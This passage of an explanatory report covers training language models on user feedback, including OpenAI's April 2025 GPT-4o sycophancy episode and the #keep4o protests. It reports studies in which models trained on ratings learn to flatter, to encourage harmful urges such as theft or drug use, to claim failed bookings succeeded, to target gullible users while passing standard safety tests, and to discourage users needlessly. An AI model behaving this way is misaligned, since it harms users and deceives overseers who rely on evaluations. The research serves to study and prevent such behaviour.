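log( probability with the later message / probability without it )
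```

If the model gave the word "water" a probability of 60% at first and 6% given the complaint, the signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely there. "YES" is still a good start to the answer, so training does not penalise it. If the next message is about something else, such as a sum, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations in which users had given feedback. The effect was mostly positive but modest. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 14.0% to 15.5% on hard problems, many of them in mathematics and coding. A smaller model in the same family improved at following instructions but got slightly worse at the hard problems. When the researchers picked conversations at random instead,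 Qwen3-8B gained less and slipped a little on the hard problems.

This method needs no separate reward model, because the model itself interprets the complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a reasonable request from an attempt to steer the model towards something harmful.

Programmers often correct a model by rewriting its code, which shows what they wanted without an explanation. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected such corrections at Tencent Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing company. Their system records the code before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion, waits until the programmer has moved on, and treats the code now between those two parts as the right answer. Another model trims that answer to a sensible length. After the model was trained on these answers, programmers accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up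 from 25.7%.

A model can also learn different things from users' behaviour than from their messages. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), training on shoppers' behaviour mainly improved an AI shopping assistant's recommendations, while training on their typed instructions mainly improved how well it dealt with their concerns.

### How noisy is the feedback?

Most answers get no reaction, which is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes an answer but has no reason to copy it. Some kinds of answer also attract more reactions than others, whatever their quality. Meta's researchers labelled every message without a heart as a 0, so a correct answer about tax that got no heart counted the same as a useless one.

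Written feedback also has problems. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of real conversations. Complaints and corrections were common, especially later in a conversation, but praise was rare. The prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

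Even finding the feedback is difficult. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to pick out the messages that contained feedback. In complete conversations, it found only 36% of them, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Liu and colleagues then used feedback found in this way to train two small models. KTO improved the weaker model, Mistral-7B, but barely changed Vicuna-7B's score on a test of short questions and lowered its score on a test of longer, harder ones. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers in response to users' complaints, and trained on the rewrites. With one of the two collections, this raised Vicuna's score on the short questions from 6.1 to 6.9 out of 10 but lowered its score on the hard ones from 26.0 to 23.4. Training instead on GPT-4o-mini's new answers to random prompts, without feedback, raised the score on the hard questions to 28.7.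 They suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may become worse at following clear instructions.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, think the problem lies partly in the tests. Researchers often use another AI model to judge which of two answers is better, and this judge may miss the faults that users point out. To check, they took good answers to hard questions and planted errors in them, such as swapping cause and effect. They asked models to improve the answers with and without simulated user feedback. They also ran a version with complaints from real conversations.

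| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

A strong AI judge then chose between the two answers in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. For the real complaints, the judge picked the fixed answer only 34% of the time when the larger model had written it and 54% when the smaller one had. The answers written without feedback tended to have more changes in style, which the judge seemed to favor. The judge also did worst on errors that a similar model could not fix unaided. On this evidence, users can point out errors that a developer's own models would miss. Even a bare statement that something was wrong helped somewhat, which suggests that a thumbs-down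 with no explanation is worth collecting.

The figures for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. A model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and human checkers agreed with it well on the planted errors but poorly on the real complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had models revise answers without changing any weights. Their result shows that the feedback contains useful information, but not that training on it improves a model.

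They also found that only 48% of the real complaints, as classified by a model, would apply to everyone who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the feedback is useful for that person, but a model trained on it may give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

### Whose chats go into training?

As of late 2026, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all train on at least some of the public's conversations with these services. The main terms are in OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023, updated November 2025).

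| Service | When the company may train on personal chats | How a user can prevent it | What happens if the user sends feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | By default, on the Free, Plus and Pro plans | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out |
| Claude | If the user allows it | Turn off the model improvement setting, or use an incognito chat | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
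| Gemini | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Turn off the setting, or use a temporary chat | With the setting off, Google still collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, and may train on them |
| Meta AI | When people share messages with its AI features | In Europe, fill in an opt-out form | Meta has trained experimental versions on hearts |

In March 2025, Google's activity setting for Gemini was on by default for adults. Fortune (2025) reported that in May of that year Meta would begin training on Europeans' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI, but not on their private WhatsApp messages.

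Anthropic also uses conversations that its safety systems flag, including to train models for its safety team. At Google, human reviewers read some chats and suggest better answers, which the company uses to improve its models. A conversation can therefore affect training even if the user never reacted.

Anthropic promises in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that once a user opts out of model training, it will leave their stored chats out of future training runs. But the data stays in models that Anthropic has already trained and in any training that has already started.

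### Who decides what a reaction is worth?

Users choose whether to press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether to rewrite the code and, within the limits of the settings, whether a company may train on their conversations, but the developer decides how to score what they do. In the short story example, a thumbs-up raised the blunt answer from 20% to 27%. If the developer had set λ_D to 2 instead of 1, the same thumbs-up would have raised it to 36%, and the user would have had no way of knowing about the change. Setting λ_D to 2 would be an ordinary adjustment, since Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a value of 10 to 15 when disliked answers outnumber liked ones by ten to one.

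Han and colleagues write that users, not researchers, define a reward signal based on hearts, which makes it harder to understand what a model learns from it. They have a point, even though Meta chose hearts over thumbs and decided how much weight to give them. Nobody at Meta set out to reward goodbyes, but the company rewarded hearts, and users happened to leave them at the end of a chat.

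## Why did user feedback make ChatGPT flatter people?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI has since explained what it thinks went wrong, but it has not published a test showing how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Five days in April

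OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained almost at once. ChatGPT was calling people geniuses, and it told one user that a joke proposal for a café serving soggy cereal had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, describe the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

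The model gave people unearned praise. More seriously, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and many wanted deeply personal advice. OpenAI admits it had not paid enough attention to that use.

By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough. It edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April.

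The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. It was the late March update, known inside OpenAI as GG, and the April update that followed it was known as HH. After OpenAI withdrew HH, Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG anyway because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

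They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH, the April update, was public for only about four days. Some of these people had been talking to ChatGPT for weeks or months, so the update alone cannot explain what happened to them.

### How a new reward can outvote an old one

OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

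A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A user asks whether a short story is ready to send to a magazine. The model can give a frank answer, which says the middle drags, or a flattering one, which says the story is superb. The primary signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.5. The thumbs signal, which predicts how much users will like an answer, gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The developer adds the two signals together:

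```
total = primary score + w · thumbs score
```

Here w is the weight that the developer puts on the thumbs signal.

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Frank |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.77 | Frank |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.40 | Flattering |

The primary signal gives each answer the same score in every row, and it always scores the frank one higher. It can lose influence without anyone reducing it. Once w passes 0.5, the thumbs signal outweighs it, and training makes flattery more likely.

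The example also shows why separate tests might miss the problem. Suppose a second change, perhaps a reward for sounding encouraging, adds 0.2 to the flattering answer's total. With that change alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.80 to 0.70. With only a thumbs signal weighted at 0.3, it leads by 0.89 to 0.77. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.97 to 0.89. A developer who tested each change separately would have had no reason to reject either. OpenAI does test many adjustments independently before combining them, though it also evaluates the combined model.

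### Were the ratings really to blame?

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It said that each change "may have played a part" and that the thumbs signal had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

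To test OpenAI's explanation, one could train the same model again without the thumbs signal and compare the two. OpenAI may have done this privately. The nearest public equivalent is Meta's experiment with hearts, in which giving users' approval more weight made a chatbot more cheerful and lowered its helpfulness score. Meta changed little except the weight, so the result makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but Meta did not measure flattery itself.

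If OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward in the April update, that reward cannot have made GG, the March version, sycophantic. Users' tastes could have influenced the earlier model in some other way. OpenAI's first statement says that it normally uses thumbs ratings to teach its models, but doesn't explain how. The new reward seems more likely to have worsened an existing tendency than to have created one, which is also what the word "amplifying" implies.

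User feedback also influenced the April update through testing. OpenAI's engineers made many slightly different versions of the update, chose a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, and tried those on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, how often people returned had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

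Choosing the final candidate that users like best would tend to favour a model that flatters them, even if ratings had played no part in training. It was also a poor check on a model trained to earn ratings, because if users' approval was misleading during training, it was likely to be misleading in the trial too, and in the same direction.

OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on the list of things for them to look for, and some were more worried about its tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a sharper warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them the team had said that HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI followed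 good numbers from users despite a warning from its own staff, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

People in the trial liked HH, but the public seemed to hate it. One possible explanation for the difference is that people enjoy flattery at first but find it irritating after many answers, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. Another is that only a minority complained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, and many quieter users may have still enjoyed it.

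### Do people prefer flattering answers?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed the human comparisons of answers that developers use to train assistants. It found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that they sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one.

That work mostly concerned agreement with stated opinions and facts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them. The preprint reported two experiments on people, and the version in the journal Science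 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third.

Researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, other users had judged that the poster did behave badly, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a large set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

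On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models did so "48% more", which could mean 58% if the increase is relative or 87% if it is in percentage points. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), argues that it is in percentage points, citing a press report that the most flattering model reached 94%, 55 points above the human level. Lee is probably right, since the chart in the Science paper labels each model with its difference from 39%.

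The experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or did not. One also varied the tone, making replies either warm or machine-like. The other also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made sycophantic or critical. The table gives the difference sycophancy made, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

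| What participants reported | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

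The last two rows are the most relevant to ChatGPT, because quality ratings and return visits are close to what OpenAI was measuring. The flattering answers did better on both, even though they left people less willing to repair a relationship. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and people are unlikely to mark a model down for flattery they don't notice. The public may have caught HH so quickly because praise for a soggy cereal café is easy to recognize as flattery, whereas a reply that calmly takes someone's side in a family argument may just look perceptive.

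A less gushing tone would not have helped much, because machine-like replies swayed people's judgement about as much as warm ones. Participants also rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as strongly.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Every reply either validated the user or disapproved, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the preference may therefore be a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. The participants were all in the United States, and they rated answers in a study instead of pressing buttons in an app. Cheng and colleagues think that training on users' satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. Their experiments make this plausible, but the researchers did not train a model to test it.

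### What OpenAI changed

Before April 2025, OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff were working on one. OpenAI did instruct models to avoid sycophancy in its *Model Spec*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even when trials on users look good. This policy would have applied to HH, but it still depends on someone being willing to block a release despite good trial results. The company also planned an optional early trial in which users could give direct feedback. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had released HH with little explanation because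 it expected the effect to be small.

OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Longer-term measures might penalise flattery that people tire of, but would do less about flattery they keep enjoying. In the experiments, people who had used a sycophantic model were keener to return to it.

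In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra does better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of emotional reliance among users under 18. These tests cover a problem related to flattery but distinct from it, since a model can encourage dependence without praising anyone.

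Sycophancy scores have mostly improved since GPT-4o. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the test-tracking site Wizwand, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* gives preliminary figures from live use, in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users with GPT-5. Anthropic reported a similar drop for its Claude 4.5 models, which scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-check of companies' announcements. In June 2026, Anthropic called sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but had a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, so the reduced flattery may have come with some needless discouragement.

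OpenAI's newer models flatter much less than GPT-4o on one test, but on another a newer model flatters more. In April 2026 results on Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, GPT-5.2 was sycophantic in 53% of cases, GPT-4o in 34% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 68%. The test is small, but the 19-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o is more than chance would usually produce over 100 cases. Without a common test, it is hard to rank the models of late 2026, and the developers' own figures show only that each has improved by its own measure.

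### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less validating and challenged delusional ideas more. Within hours, people were protesting online under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. Some users had named it, and one wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% of posts described depending on it for work, including one by a creative professional who had used it as a business partner. Others objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% appealed to users' rights or consent, compared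 with 15% of the rest.

OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One of his goals was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman wrote that month that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company gave users a choice of personalities, including a friendly one.

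OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had written of hundreds of millions, which would mean several times as many. The percentage also understates how many people liked GPT-4o, since those on free accounts could not choose it. Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save it. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026).

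Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, and had an AI model sort them. About 23,000 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could give two:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its responses | 31% |
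| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| Nothing else could replace it | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history of working together | 11% |

It would be unfair to conclude that the protesters simply wanted flattery. They were defending a model that OpenAI had already made less sycophantic than HH, many of them relied on it for practical tasks, and much of their anger was about having no say. They were also few. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, and those Lai studied came from only 381.

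Still, the style they missed was hard to separate from the one that worried OpenAI. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff wrote, in a post that Wu quotes, that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their attachment a safety problem. If so, the protests are weak evidence that GPT-4o was good for its users, because someone who relies on a flattering companion would probably defend it whether it was helping or harming them. But one could use the same reasoning to dismiss any product's loyal users, and some of the protesters said that GPT-4o had helped them through depression.

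The protests also changed ChatGPT for people who had never joined them. OpenAI says that feedback from users who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained more personality, more help with creative work, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering model in April 2025 because users complained publicly, and four months later it also listened to a different group who complained publicly that the model's successor was cold.

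## What if the AI learns to influence the users who rate it?

When a developer trains an AI to earn approval, the AI can earn it by serving users better or by changing what they approve of. A writing assistant, for example, could get more thumbs-up by giving sharper critiques or by convincing writers that their drafts need no work. Training would reinforce either behavior, because both raise the ratings.

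### Four simulated services

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on user feedback would make a model manipulative. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other AI models played the users and rated the model's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both with KTO, then let the new version talk to more users. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

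| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful urge, such as gambling, drug use or theft | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on actions | The user taking a risk, such as trying smoking, and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
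| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering selling medicine from her workplace. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

In therapy talk and political questions, the model wrote only one reply, so it learned what some users already wanted to hear rather than how to change them. In the advice setting, it affected what people did next, which in turn affected their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming", which exploits flaws in how people rate. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users, which their experiment did not try to produce.

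### Two users in a hundred

Most people would not approve of a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Only 2% were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The model received background notes on each user. These described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

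The model learned to encourage the gameable 2% of users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everybody would have lost it good ratings from the other 98%, and encouraging nobody would have lost it some from the 2%, so it could get the highest total only by telling the two groups apart.

The model learned to target gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed systematically only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red, and learned this faster than with the original notes. In another version, the opening information was identical for both groups, so the model had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully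 in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

### Why the tests and safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. In the sycophancy tests, the model answers quiz questions in which the user hints at an answer, or comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution that the user claims to like or dislike. In the toxicity test, it completes unfinished sentences. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. A model that misbehaves only with certain users can easily pass a test that doesn't include them.

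The researchers then mixed examples from two public safety datasets into the training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the scores on the standard tests. A developer relying on those tests would have thought the model was getting safer.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it made the problem harder to see. The trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these nudges, although its instructions explained that users could not see the error messages and that hiding them was deceptive.

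In therapy talk the filter failed for a different reason. It caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned from the borderline ones that remained and became openly harmful anyway.

Asking the model to reason before it replied did not help much either. Its written reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, its reasoning laid out a plan to encourage a man to take methamphetamine, partly because validating his beliefs would "keep him coming back to therapy". This may not have been a deliberate strategy, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, and the prompt had pressed the model hard to explain its motives.

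### Would it happen with real people?

The simulated world was unrealistic in ways that favoured bad behaviour. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took a harmful risk were designed to enjoy it. Williams and colleagues admit this, but reply that only a small minority of real users would need to give such feedback for the problem to arise. The 2% result supports them, as long as the real minority leaves clues that a model can detect.

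Model size matters less. The researchers saw the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. These models are all small compared with commercial assistants, and it is unclear whether a more capable model would be better at resisting the incentive or exploiting it.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) revisited the therapy, advice and political settings. Safety training lessened or worsened the harmful behaviour, depending on how the researchers had designed the environment. The gameable users who wanted encouragement gave lower ratings to hedged or evasive replies and higher ratings to replies that asked questions. Harmfulness did not fully predict the ratings, so a model could be learning a style that these users like along with the harmful content.

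Real people can also reward a model for misleading them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human preferences and asked people to check the models' answers, usually within 3 to 10 minutes. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. These people were checking answers for a study, so the result is weak evidence about how someone seeking advice on a personal problem would respond.

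The clearest evidence from deployed systems is of cruder ways to earn good ratings. Meta's chatbot said goodbye too often after training on heart reactions. Han and colleagues also found that their model for predicting hearts was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so it would have done little to discourage false answers that users liked. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes another chatbot, reports that thumbs-up, like hearts, tended to come at the end of a conversation. After a failed experiment, the chatbot's developers stopped using predicted thumbs-up directly as a training reward and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

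Real users may punish bad service in some cases and reward it in others. Cursor expects programmers to notice and punish it, and many ChatGPT users complained about GPT-4o's flattery. But *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, using an AI model to flag those in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, made moral judgements for them or taken over a personal decision. The flagged exchanges got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

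Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values. These users often said they regretted it, and some told Claude "it wasn't me" after sending a message it had drafted. But ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. People seem to give low ratings for harm they notice, but someone who has just accepted a conspiracy theory does not experience it as harm.

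This evidence is observational, so Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same people would have rated a different answer, and the data do not show that training on ratings caused Claude's behaviour. Severe cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were, which suggests that a developer can weaken the incentive in raw user ratings without removing it.

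A randomised trial gives better evidence that an AI can change what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted eager for a relationship.

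People initially found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet those who had talked to the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, and their interest in future AI companionship was about 6 points higher. The warmer versions did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. In a parallel trial, people who had only one conversation showed no clear increase in interest in AI companionship a month later.

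Users liked the moderately warm version more than the warmest one, and nobody had trained these models to increase demand for themselves. But if a month of conversation can increase someone's desire for AI companionship, a developer who trains on that person's later ratings is partly measuring its own product's effect on them.

### Which version of the user should count?

If an AI can change a user's preferences, developers have to decide whether it should satisfy the preferences the user started with or the ones it helped create. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θ for a person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ(a) for how someone in that state would rate an action a. Standard methods assume that θ stays fixed, but in this model the AI's actions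 can change it.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such material and rates each dose at −100. One dose turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further dose at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is always worth 0 and that the AI acts three times. If Bob's state of mind is θ₀ at the first action, θ₁ at the second, θ₂ at the third and θ₃ at the end, there are at least three ways to add up the ratings:

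```
Bob at each moment:    R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂)
Bob at the start:      R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₀(a₁) + R_θ₀(a₂)
Bob at the end:        R_θ₃(a₀) + R_θ₃(a₁) + R_θ₃(a₂)
```

| Whose judgement counts | Three doses of conspiracy theories | Doing nothing | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Convert him |
| Bob at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Leave him alone |
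| Bob at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Convert him |

Trusting the original Bob is a problem if he was already a conspiracy theorist when he started using the AI. Under that rule, the AI should keep him one, and win him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits influence that people would probably object to or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. One of the strictest allows the AI to act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would be at least as happy with the result as with no AI at all, which in Bob's case means the AI must do nothing.

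Ruling out all influence would be a poor solution, because students and therapy patients often want to change. The mathematics can't show which changes are acceptable, because the numbers could be exactly the same if the AI had introduced Bob to something worthwhile he had expected to hate, and many people would approve of that. Carroll and colleagues still think AI could learn to make acceptable trade-offs, since people help one another without a complete theory of how to do it.

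Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube, faced this problem before chatbots did. Many count clicks as they happen, so in effect they use Bob's judgement at each moment. In 2023, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender of political content that was trained to maximise clicks. It learned to polarise its simulated users early on, which made it easier to get clicks from them later.

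Training an AI to look further ahead doesn't reliably stop it from influencing users. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored training its recommender to optimize over longer periods. But a longer period also gives the AI more time to benefit from influencing users. Converting Bob loses the AI 100 points if it acts only once, breaks even if it acts twice, and gains points if it acts three times.

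### Asking again after the consequences

A developer could also wait to ask for a rating until users know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tried this with AI advisers for shopping, restaurants and online courses. They simulated the consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful. In the shopping version, a model playing the customer talked to the adviser and decided what to buy. It rated the adviser only after learning whether the product met its needs.

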